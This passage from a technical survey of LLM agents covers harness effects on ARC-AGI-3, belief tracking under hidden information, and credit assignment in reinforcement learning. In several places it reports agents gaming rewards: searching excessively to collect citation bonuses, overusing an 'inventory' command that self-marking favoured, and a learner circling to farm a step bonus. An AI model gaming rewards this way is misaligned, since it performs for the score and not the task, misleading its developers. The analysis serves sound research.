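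The 37-point gain may not come from retained reasoning alone, because the Provider Adapter also keeps a longer conversation, and so more of what the agent has seen and done. According to Fox and colleagues, ARC Prize's reference agents see only the last three to five boards. The bottom row of the table suggests that the longer history matters a lot. With reasoning effort set to none, there should be little hidden reasoning to retain, yet the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%.

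Fox and colleagues' experiments on ARC-AGI-3 support the idea that a full record can account for much of an agent's performance. On the 25 public games, with up to 500 actions per game, GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% as an ordinary coding agent and 41.2% with the PRO-LONG log. When they cut the model's context from 244,000 tokens to 64,000, the agent without the log got worse, but the agent with it did not. Deleting the agent's own notes after every call had almost no effect when it had the log.

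The way the agent reads the log matters too:

| Tools available to GPT-5.5 | Score |
|---|---|
| Read files | 23.1% |
| Also search for text patterns | 27.2% |
| Also run Python | 38.3% |
| Also write and edit files | 41.2% |

The agent gained most from analysing its history with code. In one case it wrote a simulation of the game's rules, replayed every recorded action through it and corrected a rule where the prediction didn't match the board. Such checks can catch the kind of false theory that ruined Opus 4.7's run. The log also can't omit something the agent later needs, as notes can.

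The log helped little in games where the current board shows almost everything. But in a maze game where the player moves two blocks at once, the agent scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it.

These results also suggest that the scores of under 1% understated what the earlier models could do. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in the standard harness and 24.0% as a coding agent with no special memory. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the public games are easier than the semi-private ones, but that can't fully explain such a large difference.

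### Do harness improvements carry over?

A good harness might contain its designers' knowledge of particular games. ARC Prize tested this before launch by hiring researchers to build harnesses using only three of the public games, then running them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes from this that a harness's gains on familiar games do not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

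That conclusion seems too strong. The game that went from zero to 97.1% was not one of the three the researchers had worked with, so the harness carried over to at least one unseen game. The example does show that such gains are uneven. PRO-LONG, by the same Duke team, also suggests that the conclusion is too strong, since its simple log raised the average score by 16 to 21 points with each of three models. But the team measured this on the public games, which harness designers can study.

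A harness can also push an agent to explore. The forum post *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes a harness that its developer worked on for four months. It makes the agent keep a map and, before every action, consider which move would reveal the most about its current hypotheses. No model finished the game until Claude Opus 5. The developer had adjusted the harness the night before, so it isn't clear how much of the success was due to the model.

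### What kind of exploration this is

ARC-AGI-3 no longer supports the claim that language models can't work out an unfamiliar environment on their own. But its games are a favourable case. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and one test is enough to establish a rule. Nothing happens while the agent thinks. It can restart a level, and many games let it undo a move. Each game also has a fixed goal that people can usually reach within 20 minutes. ARC Prize notes that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

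A developer could also generate many similar games and train a model on them, which would let it rely on prior knowledge instead of exploring. The foundation thinks something like this happened with its earlier tests, because Gemini 3 used their colour code in its reasoning when the prompt had not mentioned it. To reduce this risk, the foundation made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones.

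Other games have been harder for agents. In July 2026, Epoch AI saw little evidence that models learned from practising its board game, though some later models did. In NetHack, an agent can do the right thing and still die, and it can't take back a fatal move. Astra's best NetHack episode reached 20.6%, but it had only the last 16 observations and no tools. That setup is closer to the harness in which it scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 than to the one in which it scored 99.9%. A full log roughly doubled the scores of GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, so the harness probably explains some of Astra's shortfall in NetHack too.

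## How do they cope when part of the situation is hidden?

Some hidden facts are easy to check. An agent can look inside the fridge to see whether the egg is there, and after that it only has to remember the answer. Other facts can't be observed directly. A web service that times out may be broken or just busy, and a bug report may describe the fault wrongly, so the agent has to weigh several unreliable clues. Prompted agents have become good at remembering, at least when the harness keeps a good record, but there is much less evidence that they can weigh clues.

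In most real tasks, agents can see only part of the situation. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of web agents that see only the open tab or part of a page and have to infer the state of the rest of the site from what they have done so far.

### Predict, then correct

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$ and a set of observations $O$. The transition probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$. The observation probability $Z(o \mid s', a)$ is the chance that the agent then observes $o$. The process also has a reward $R(s,a)$, a discount factor and a starting belief. The belief state $b(s)$ gives the probability of each state $s$, given the actions and observations so far.

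After each action, the belief changes in two steps. The agent first predicts how its action will have changed the world:

$$\bar{b}(s') = \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

It then corrects the prediction using what it observes:

$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(o \mid s', a)\,\bar{b}(s')}{\sum_{s''} Z(o \mid s'', a)\,\bar{b}(s'')}$$

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that the egg is in the fridge and a 2% chance that it is in a certain drawer. Opening the fridge doesn't move the egg, so the prediction step changes nothing. The agent then sees no egg, which has probability 0 if the egg is in the fridge and 1 if it is anywhere else. The fridge's probability therefore drops to 0, and every other place's probability is divided by 0.6, which raises the drawer's to 3.3%. In a kitchen where nobody else moves things, each update only rules out the places searched and rescales the rest.

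The belief contains everything about the past that matters for the next choice, so an agent that knows it could discard its history and still act as well as possible. Computing the best action from a belief exactly becomes infeasible as problems grow, so classical solvers such as POMCP sample possible futures instead.

### The tiger

The standard example has two doors, with a tiger behind one of them. The agent gets a reward of 10 for opening the safe door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, for a reward of −1. It then hears a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time and from the other side otherwise.

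After one growl from the left, the chance that the tiger is on the left is 0.85. Opening the right-hand door is then worth

$$0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$$

After a second growl from the left, the chance is

$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 0.97$$

| Growls heard | Chance the tiger is on the left | Value of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −45 |
| Left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
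| Left, left | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| Left, right | 0.50 | −45 |
| Left, right, left | 0.85 | −6.5 |

Opening a door is worthwhile only when the agent has heard at least two more growls from one side than from the other. An agent that is 85% sure should therefore give up another point to listen again, even though listening itself never earns a reward.

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, point out that lookahead can miss this kind of risk. Their example is a driver who wants to change lanes and hasn't checked the blind spot. If the simulated futures contain no car there, changing lanes looks safe. Similarly, an agent that has heard one growl and simulates opening the safer door four times has a 52% chance ($0.85^4$) of never meeting the tiger in the simulations.

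### The same belief in different words

In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) argue that chain-of-thought and ReAct agents have a structural problem when part of the situation is hidden. An agent that has heard "left, right" and one that has heard "right, left" should have the same belief and so behave the same way. But a language model chooses its action from the text in its context, and the two texts differ, so it may not act the same way. It might give more weight to the latest growl, or to whichever side its own thoughts mentioned most.

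ReAct's thoughts don't solve the problem of hidden information, because in Kim and colleagues' formal description the model samples each thought from the same context. In a task where the agent listens for growls to work out which door hides a tiger, a thought can contain an estimate such as "the tiger is probably on the left", but no rule makes that estimate follow from the growls.

However, the belief is a function of the history, so a model that reads the full history has enough information to work it out exactly. The argument therefore shows only that a prompted agent can act differently on equivalent histories. Experiments are needed to measure how often it does so and how much that hurts performance.

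### Handing the arithmetic to a program

Chattopadhayay and Halder address this with a small program outside the model that performs the two-step update. The model sees only the resulting probabilities, such as "tiger-left: 0.8500", and not the history, so two histories with the same belief produce the same prompt. This guarantees consistent treatment, but the model can still make bad decisions from the probabilities.

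Their abstract lists six competing methods, including chain-of-thought, ReAct and two classical solvers. To save money, they ran only two, both with GPT-4o. One is given only the latest observation, and the other rewrites a plain-language summary of its belief at each step. The results cover 40 episodes of each task.

| Measure | Latest observation only | Written belief | Belief-State Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
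| Tiger: safe door opened | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Tiger: average return | −12.0 | −12.0 | +3.1 |
| Tiger: extra listens per episode | 0 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Network attack: average return | −5.4 | +7.9 | −2.8 |
| Network attack: machines compromised, of 6 | 1.95 | 2.45 | 2.53 |

The Tiger result is weak evidence of how well a written belief works. Each episode began with one growl, and both rivals always opened a door immediately, so the agent with the written belief never had a second growl to combine with the first. Chattopadhayay and Halder's printed prompts for both rivals also omit that hearing is 85% reliable, a figure built into the engine's probabilities. GPT-4o may have learned it anyway, because the problem is famous and the prompt names it. The engine's score also varied between runs. In a separate run of 25 episodes with the same settings, it opened the safe door 84% of the time and its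 average return was −9.2.

In the second task, the agent has to find out which of six machines on a simulated network are vulnerable, which gives 64 possible states, using scans that are sometimes wrong. The agent with the written belief had the highest average return, but the differences between the three agents were well within the noise.

This task also provided the only direct test of the original argument. Chattopadhayay and Halder found 24 pairs of histories that should lead to the same belief and measured how much the agent's choice of action differed within each pair, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 0.69 (completely different). The median was 0.043 for the written belief and 0 for both the engine and the agent that saw only the latest observation, though that agent varied less than the engine. The predicted effect appeared, but it was small, and the sample is tiny.

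The engine's larger limit is that somebody has to supply $T$ and $Z$. These tables are known for the Tiger problem, but nobody has them for a live shopping site. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) tries to learn them from records of earlier runs, with help from a language model, but errors in the learned tables can make the engine's results wrong.

The number of possible arrangements is another limit. If ten objects could each be in any of 36 places, there would be $36^{10}$ arrangements, or about 3.7 million billion. If the objects' locations are independent, a program can track each object separately, which takes only 360 numbers.

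Kumar and colleagues do this for ALFWorld. Their program keeps a list of probabilities for each object, and the agent can query it at any time with questions such as "where is the egg?" They tested this with ReAct and with Kim and colleagues' variant of it, on ALFWorld and two other text games, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They report that access to the program improved performance. But they wrote the program by hand for each game, and the ALFWorld version is set up in advance with the places the game allows for each kind of object. Some of the gain may come from that information, which the agent doesn't have on its own.

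### Beliefs written as text

In most environments nobody can list the possible states, so other researchers represent the agent's beliefs in words. In Singh, Khan and colleagues' *Agent-BRACE* (2026), one model writes short claims about the world, such as where the agent is, which rooms connect and what it is carrying. It gives each claim one of seven labels, from "confirmed" through "probable" and "possible" to "unknown". A second model chooses the action using only the goal, these claims and the latest observation.

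They trained both models together by reinforcement learning on text-adventure quests, then tested them on new quests, treasure hunts and cooking tasks. The table shows average success rates over the three kinds of game.

| Agent | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, prompted | 29.2% | 47.8% |
| ReAct, trained | 45.3% | 54.2% |
| Acting without thoughts, trained | 58.3% | 74.0% |
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8% | 79.3% |
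| Agent-BRACE with only "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Agent-BRACE with an untrained claim writer | 51.3% | 56.7% |

The graded labels helped, and training the model that writes the claims helped more. The gain therefore doesn't come from the format of the belief alone, and a prompt that just asks for labelled claims would probably gain much less. Agent-BRACE's advantage also varied by task. With Qwen3-4B, it scored 69.0% at cooking, below the 75.5% of the trained agent that acted without thoughts. On ALFWorld, Agent-BRACE scored 30.7% and the trained agent without thoughts 27.9%.

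The labels were not very accurate as probabilities. Singh and colleagues converted them to numbers and computed the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, where 0 is perfect. The score improved from 0.40 at the start of an episode to 0.28 after 14 steps. That is still worse than the chance level of 0.25, the score for calling every claim 50% likely, though they describe it as well below chance. The conversion may explain part of the error, because it counts "unknown" as a probability of zero, even though a claim whose truth is unknown could easily be true.

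The agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) stores a probability and summaries of its evidence, and updates them by having the model rewrite them. The paper calls this a working-memory scaffold, not Bayesian inference, because the model follows no explicit rule for how much each piece of evidence should count.

In *PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the model keeps a short description of its current stage, such as "find the milk", the actions it has already tried at that stage, and the few past observations it judged worth saving. It uses no probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 81.0% of tasks across eight environments, compared with 65.4% for the best earlier model trained on the same data.

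Most of that gain probably comes from better training examples. On ALFWorld, a small model with the full history in its context scored 48.5%. Training it only on the actions that advanced the task raised this to 80.5%, and replacing the wasteful actions with useful ones raised it to 84.5%. Switching from the full history to PABU's short record then added 5.5 points and halved the number of tokens the model had to read.

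A short record can do lasting damage if it keeps only one conclusion. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, describe an agent that gets several timeouts from a web service and writes down "API X failed". From then on it avoids the service, so it never sees the evidence that would correct the note. Their agent stores rival explanations side by side, such as a permanent failure and a temporary limit on requests. When new evidence of strength $\Delta$ supports an explanation with probability $p$, the new probability is

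$$p' = \min\big(1 - (1-p)(1-\Delta),\ 0.99\big)$$

If $p$ and $\Delta$ are both 0.5, the result is 0.75. The result is capped at 0.99, so the agent is never certain. This isn't a true belief state either, because the probabilities of rival explanations don't have to add up to 1, but it gives the agent a reason to try the service again. Liao and colleagues report the best average results among the memory methods they compared, on ALFWorld and on questions about long conversations.

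### A history that keeps growing

An agent can also lose track of the situation because it has too much text to read. If each step adds 400 tokens and the agent rereads its whole history at every step, it has processed about half a million tokens after 50 steps. The few lines that still matter are mixed in with old searches and failed commands.

*HiAgent* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shortens the history by subgoal. The model names a subgoal, such as loosening the nuts on a wheel, and acts until it decides the subgoal is complete. The harness then replaces the actions and observations for that subgoal with a short summary, so only those for the current subgoal stay in full. The model can retrieve the details of a finished subgoal if it needs them.

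With GPT-4 Turbo and a limit of 30 steps, HiAgent doubled the average success rate on five tasks from 21% to 42% and shortened the context by 35%. When the model named subgoals but kept the full history, its success rate was 20 points lower than HiAgent's. HiAgent's gains ranged from none at moving objects between rooms to a rise from 10% to 60% at changing a tyre. One of the tasks was Blocksworld, where nothing is hidden, so HiAgent is mainly evidence that a cluttered context hurts performance. In Jericho, a set of text adventures that the player has to explore, success rose only from 5% to 10%.

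*ReAcTree* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives each subgoal its own ReAct agent with its own short history. An agent can pass part of its job to new agents and specify how their results combine. In a sequence, every agent has to succeed, while in a fallback, the agents try in turn until one succeeds. To find a pudding, for example, one agent searches the kitchen, and a second searches the living room if the first fails. All the agents share a record of where they have seen each object.

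The main test used 100 household tasks in multi-room homes, where the agent sees only what is near it. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-72B.

| Memory | ReAct | ReAcTree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 31% |
| Shared record of object locations | 18% | 47% |
| Examples from similar past tasks | 26% | 48% |
| Both | 31% | 61% |

The fallback matters because it makes the agent move on after a failed search. On a task that involved fetching wine, the ReAct agent never left the kitchen, although the wine was in the bedroom. When Choi and colleagues allowed only sequences, ReAcTree's success rate fell from 61% to 46%. A fallback is a crude version of a belief. It ranks the places where the pudding might be and crosses them off, but doesn't assign each one a probability.

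Search was still the most common cause of failure, accounting for 13 of the full system's 39 failed tasks. Agents gave up before checking every place, looped within one room or went back to rooms they had already searched. Splitting the task also takes longer. On 19 tasks that both methods solved with Llama 3.1 70B, ReAcTree took 199 seconds on average and ReAct took 109.

### Can a capable model keep track by itself?

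A separate belief might be unnecessary if a good enough model already forms one internally. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to think it could. To predict the next observation well, a model has to average over the hidden states, weighted by how likely each one is. A model trained to predict text could therefore form something like a belief in its internal activity, where a simple probe could read it. This argument doesn't show that the belief is accurate, or that the model uses it when choosing an action.

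*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one test, a model saw 100 flips of a biased coin and predicted the next flip after each one. For a model with no prior knowledge of the coin, the correct probability of heads after $h$ heads in $n$ flips is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. Larger models told the coins apart better, but they were often overconfident, giving probabilities close to 0 or 1 when the correct figure was moderate.

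Part of this may come from the question itself. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best single prediction is always heads, so a model asked for the next flip has some reason to favour heads too strongly. But a similar gap appeared in a test with film ratings, where larger models were better at inferring what type of viewer had given the ratings and still didn't reliably use this to predict the viewer's rating of another film.

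In the tiger problem, a model with this kind of overconfidence might be 95% sure where the tiger is after one growl. It would then value opening the other door at +4.5, when the expected reward is really −6.5.

Samanta and colleagues also gave the models the same flips in two formats, either one at a time in a conversation or all at once in a single prompt. The small models' estimates visibly differed between the two. Chattopadhayay and Halder had predicted this effect, in which equal evidence presented in different text produces different beliefs. The effect shrank as the models grew, but the overconfidence remained.

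These models are from the 2024 Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Samanta and colleagues also read each probability directly from the model's next token, so the model could not reason first. A current reasoning model could write out the calculation. An agent that can run code could write its own belief program, much as GPT-5.5 wrote simulations of the ARC-AGI-3 games to check its theories.

Current models track a great deal without a separate belief. To score nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, with a harness that retained its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra had to work out and remember many hidden rules. But observations in those games are always reliable, so the score doesn't show that the model can weigh uncertain clues. However, Kumar and colleagues found that agents did better with a belief they could consult, though only one of the models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, came from a leading developer.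 None of these experiments compares a leading late-2026 model's choices with the exact belief after a series of unreliable clues.

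## What does training on outcomes add to prompting?

A prompted agent keeps nothing from a success or failure unless its harness stores some text about it. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, and developers have used it to make models write out a chain of thought without being told to. To train a reasoning model, they collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions or coding tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, and the training program adjusts the weights to make correct attempts more likely and the others less likely. If attempts with long working, checks and changes of direction are correct more often, the model will write more text of that kind, without anyone having to show it how to reason.

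### Which habits can training strengthen?

Training on outcomes can only strengthen what the model already does some of the time. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, using small models that they trained from scratch so that they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. The task was to craft an item by combining ingredients in at most 20 turns. Some solutions in the training data included reasoning backwards from the target to the recipe needed next, while others gave only the choice of ingredients.

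They then trained the models further on tasks of nine or more steps, with one of two signals. With outcome reward, a model received 1 for crafting the item and 0 otherwise. With distillation, a teacher model that already did well at the task gave feedback on every token the student wrote. The table shows average success over short, medium and long tasks.

| Solution styles in the model's reading | Before | After outcome reward | After distillation |
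|---|---|---|---|
| Four good | 79.3% | 79.2% | 78.2% |
| Four good, four bad | 26.1% | 38.5% | 41.3% |
| Four good, eight bad | 15.2% | 13.6% | 33.8% |

Neither signal helped a model that had read only good solutions, because it had no other styles to choose from. When the model had read an even mix of good and bad solutions, both signals made the good styles more common. Men and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning selects a way of working that the model has already learned, and that models learn facts, such as the recipes themselves, better from ordinary examples. The reasoning also became longer or shorter to match the better style.

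Outcome reward failed on the third model when the training tasks were long, but it raised the average to 22.6% when they had at most five steps. Distillation worked better on long tasks, but it needs a teacher that can already do the task, and the third model still solved only 5.3% of the long tasks afterwards. These are toy models in a made-up world, so the percentages won't carry over to commercial models, but the reason outcome reward fails on long tasks is general.

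### One score for twenty steps

Reinforcement learning of this kind uses the policy gradient, the direction in which to change the weights $\theta$ to increase the expected reward $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)\right]$$

The advantage $A_t$ is the credit for step $t$. If it is positive, the update makes action $a_t$ more likely in context $c_t$, and if it is negative, less likely. Choosing $A_t$ is difficult when the only reward comes at the end.

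Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, has the model attempt the same task several times. It compares each attempt's reward $R_i$ with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and gives the result to every step of the attempt:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a 20-step task. Two succeed and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two attempts below each contain 19 good steps and one mistake, which caused one attempt to fail but did no harm in the other.

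| Attempt | Credit for each good step | Credit for the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Success | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Failure | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The update encourages the mistake in the successful attempt as strongly as the good steps around it, and discourages 19 good steps in the failed one.

With enough attempts, these errors average out. Suppose an agent takes a certain detour in half its attempts, and the detour lowers its chance of success from 55% to 45%. Measured against the 50% average, each attempt with the detour scores +0.5 or −0.5, while the detour's true effect is −0.05. After about 400 such attempts, the standard error of the average score falls to half the size of that effect. A chain of 20 steps contains many such decisions, and all of them receive the same score.

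If every attempt in a group fails, the rewards are identical and the update is zero. An agent that succeeds in 1% of its attempts and makes eight attempts per task will produce such a group 92% of the time. Men and colleagues report these vanishing updates in some of their runs on long tasks. A maths problem also gives one reward for a long text, but a capable model solves many maths problems from the start. It may not solve many long agent tasks, and sparse reward is then a problem again.

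### Credit in hindsight

One remedy is to look back from the outcome and ask which steps made it more likely. Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced this idea, hindsight credit assignment, in 2019. It compares how often the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ with how often it took that action in attempts that went on to succeed:

$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

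A ratio above 1 means the action is more common in successful attempts than in attempts overall. Suppose an agent holding a cold egg goes to the microwave in a third of its attempts and succeeds in 80% of those. In the rest it wanders off and succeeds in 20%. It then succeeds in 40% of all attempts, and it went to the microwave in two-thirds of those successes. The ratio for going to the microwave is therefore 2/3 divided by 1/3, which is 2, and the ratio for wandering off is 0.5.

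Estimating $h$ is hard because a language model can phrase its actions in endless ways. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the agent's own model to estimate it. After the episode, their method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the prompt and measures the probability the model now assigns to each action it took. This takes 8.3% of the training time, since the model scores existing text without generating more. HCAPO then multiplies the reward by the estimated ratio and adds the result to GRPO's credit.

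HCAPO divides each action's probability by the average for the same attempt, whereas the formula divides it by the probability the action had before the outcome was known. An obvious action, such as opening a closed fridge, can therefore score well just for being obvious. HCAPO also multiplies by the reward for the attempt, so if a failure earns 0, every step in it has a hindsight score of 0 and HCAPO can't pick out the good ones.

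Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, get the ratio without the extra reading. In the microwave example, 2 is also 80% divided by 40%, the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. When every action has one predictable result, this always holds, so the method only needs each situation's chance of success, $\Phi(s)$. GraphHCA pools a group of eight attempts into one graph and merges identical situations. It sets $\Phi$ to 1 at the goal and 0 at a failure, and works out the rest from

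$$\Phi(s) = 0.95 \times \text{average of } \Phi(s') \text{ over the attempts that passed through } s$$

where $s'$ is the next situation. The credit for a step is $\log \Phi(s') - \log \Phi(s)$, with very small values of $\Phi$ raised to 0.01. GraphHCA rescales this among all the actions taken from the same situation, then adds GRPO's credit.

Suppose an agent attempts the egg task eight times. In two attempts it never finds the eggs, in two it finds them but walks past, and in four it takes one. In two of those four, it heats the egg and succeeds. In the other two, it puts the egg down cold and fails.

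| Action | Outcome of the attempt | GRPO credit | GraphHCA credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the egg | Success | +1.73 | +2.44 |
| Heat the egg | Success | +1.73 | +2.73 |
| Take the egg | Failure | −0.58 | +0.13 |
| Put the egg down cold | Failure | −0.58 | −1.58 |
| Walk past the eggs | Failure | −0.58 | −1.99 |

Taking the egg now earns positive credit even in the attempts that failed later, because other attempts succeeded from the same situation. But a situation that only one attempt reached gets no step-level credit. Merging also treats two agents in the same place as equally likely to succeed, even if only one of them has seen where the egg is, so the estimate is less reliable when part of the situation is hidden.

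When Zhu and colleagues scored each situation by its best continuation instead of the average over attempts, the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld fell from 95.7% to 90.1%.

### Credit from surprise and from citations

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents GACA, which blends two existing kinds of credit. One is GRPO's score for the whole attempt, and the other is a step score that Feng and colleagues devised, which compares what followed the same observation in different attempts. The blend depends on how improbable the model found its own response at that step, divided by the average for the attempt. If that figure is $c_t$, the step score gets the weight

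$$\lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1)$$

and the attempt score gets the rest. The rationale is that a surprising response probably marks a point where the agent could have done several different things, so the choice there is more likely to matter. When the researchers resampled responses from 64 situations, the model did disagree with itself more at the high-scoring ones (18% of pairs against 10%).

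On ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GACA reached 96.9% and the best fixed blend 93.1%. Shuffling the surprise scores among the steps of each attempt lowered the result to 88.5%, which is good evidence that the scores are informative. But each result comes from the checkpoint that did best in evaluation during a single training run.

The agent can also name the important steps itself. In Yin, Yin and colleagues' *Self-Credit* (2026), an agent that searches documents summarises its history whenever its context fills up, and cites the turns that supplied key evidence. The training program then checks the citations against the other attempts at the same question:

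- If at least two successful attempts cite a similar turn and no failed one does, the turn gets extra credit.
- If both successful and failed attempts cite it, the turn gets no bonus.
- If at least two failed attempts cite it and no successful one does, the turn gets an extra penalty.

Yin and colleagues tested Self-Credit on BrowseComp-Plus rather than ALFWorld or WebShop. BrowseComp-Plus questions require many searches through a fixed document collection. Qwen3-32B answered 10.8% of them with no training, 33.3% after GRPO and 47.0% after Self-Credit. The strongest rival method reached 41.4%, a gap of about five questions out of 83. The untrained model had no way to summarise its history, so 10.8% understates what prompting could do.

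Without the penalty for repeated failures, accuracy fell to 34.9%, lower than with plain credit for every cited turn in a successful attempt. A smaller model trained without the penalty searched excessively and didn't learn to commit to an answer, apparently because it was collecting the bonus for citations.

### How much better than a prompt?

The table compares success rates on the same two base models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The GRPO row is from Tan and colleagues. The GACA paper uses these models too but reports no prompted baseline.

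| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, prompted | 12.8% | 11.3% | 31.2% | 19.5% |
| Reflexion, prompted | 21.8% | 21.9% | 42.7% | 28.8% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| HCAPO | 87.0% | 68.5% | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| GraphHCA | 95.7% | 81.3% | 96.9% | 82.4% |
| GACA | 96.9% | 81.0% | 98.2% | 83.6% |

Training on outcomes alone more than doubled the ReAct score in every column, and the best of the newer methods added another 17 to 25 points. The ranking of the trained methods is less certain. When Zhu and colleagues ran GRPO themselves, the 7B model scored 75.4% on WebShop instead of 66.1%, a difference larger than most of the gaps between the newer methods.

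The prompted baseline is also unreliable. In Wang, Wu and colleagues' *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026), ReAct on the same 7B model scored 42.2% on ALFWorld and 7.8% on WebShop. Tan and colleagues list prompted GPT-4o at 48.0% on ALFWorld, but Kim and colleagues got 85.1% from the same model with ReAct and a different harness. A better prompt and harness would therefore close part of the gap, though probably not most of it for models this small.

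High scores on ALFWorld don't show that a model can handle unfamiliar places either, as Ye and colleagues found when they moved the objects around.

### Rewarding each step

A more direct way to deal with a late reward is to supply earlier ones. A separate model, called a process reward model, scores each intermediate step, usually after training on steps that people have labelled as good or bad. Tan and colleagues object that the labels are expensive and noisy, and that the scores become unreliable in situations unlike the labelled data. Researchers can also produce scores without labels by having the agent finish the task several times from a given step and counting the successes. That takes many more episodes and an environment that the harness can reset.

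Step rewards can also change what the agent is trying to do. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that a bonus is safe if it has the form

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ can be any score for a situation and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If $\gamma$ is 1, picking up an egg might earn +1 and putting it back −1, so repeating the two gains nothing. With a flat bonus of +1 for picking up an egg, an agent could earn more by doing it fifty times than by cooking it once.

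The simplest way to judge each of an agent's actions is to have its own model do it. In *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the model reread each finished attempt and mark every action +1 or −1. In a text game about cooking, it gave +1 to the "inventory" command, which only lists what the agent is carrying, 81% of the time. After an agent was trained on these marks, the command made up 24% of its actions.

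They add a reward for accurate self-assessment. It compares the average mark the model gives its steps in an attempt with the share of the available score that the attempt earned, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The model gets +1 if the gap is 0.1 or less and −1 if it is 0.6 or more. With Llama 3 8B, test success on the cooking game was 17.8% for prompted ReAct, 24.5% after training on the game's own reward, 25.6% with uncalibrated marks added and 28.9% with calibrated ones. The gains are modest, perhaps because the calibration checks only the average, so a model that approved the right number of steps, but the wrong ones, would still get +1.

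In Self-Guide, a method from Wang, Wu and colleagues, the agent writes a short assessment of its progress before each action. During training, a positive assessment adds 0.1 to the reward and a negative one subtracts 0.1. If success is worth 1, an agent that fails after 20 steps but assesses every step positively gets 2, more than it would get for succeeding with neutral assessments. The researchers know that this reward is not of the safe form, so they leave it out for the first half of training, phase it in, and phase it out before the end.

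| Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, prompted | 42.2% | 7.8% |
| ReAct with written assessments, prompted | 55.5% | 13.3% |
| GRPO | 83.6% | 65.6% |
| GRPO with written assessments | 92.2% | 76.6% |
| GRPO with assessments that also earn reward | 95.3% | 80.5% |

Most of the improvement over GRPO came from having the agent write assessments of its progress, and using them as a reward added only three or four points. Writing a sentence about progress helps the agent choose its next action, as Kim and colleagues also found with prompting alone, and training makes that sentence more useful.

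### Rewards written by a language model

A language model can also write the reward for a different learner. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 read a description of a grid puzzle and wrote a short program that gives bonuses for intermediate steps, such as picking up a key. The bonuses were for a neural network that learns these puzzles by trial and error and doesn't use language.

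In the iterative version, the learner first trained for 500 episodes. An automatic check then looked for warning signs, such as a high reward with few successes, and Claude rewrote the program up to three times. The table shows success rates after full training.

| Puzzle | No added reward | Written once | After iteration | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
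| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

In DoorKey, the learner has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. It rarely reaches the goal by chance, and the bonuses guide it through the stages. Some of the programs behind the 58.3% average worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all. One bad program gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, so the learner walked in circles to collect it and solved the puzzle about 5% of the time.

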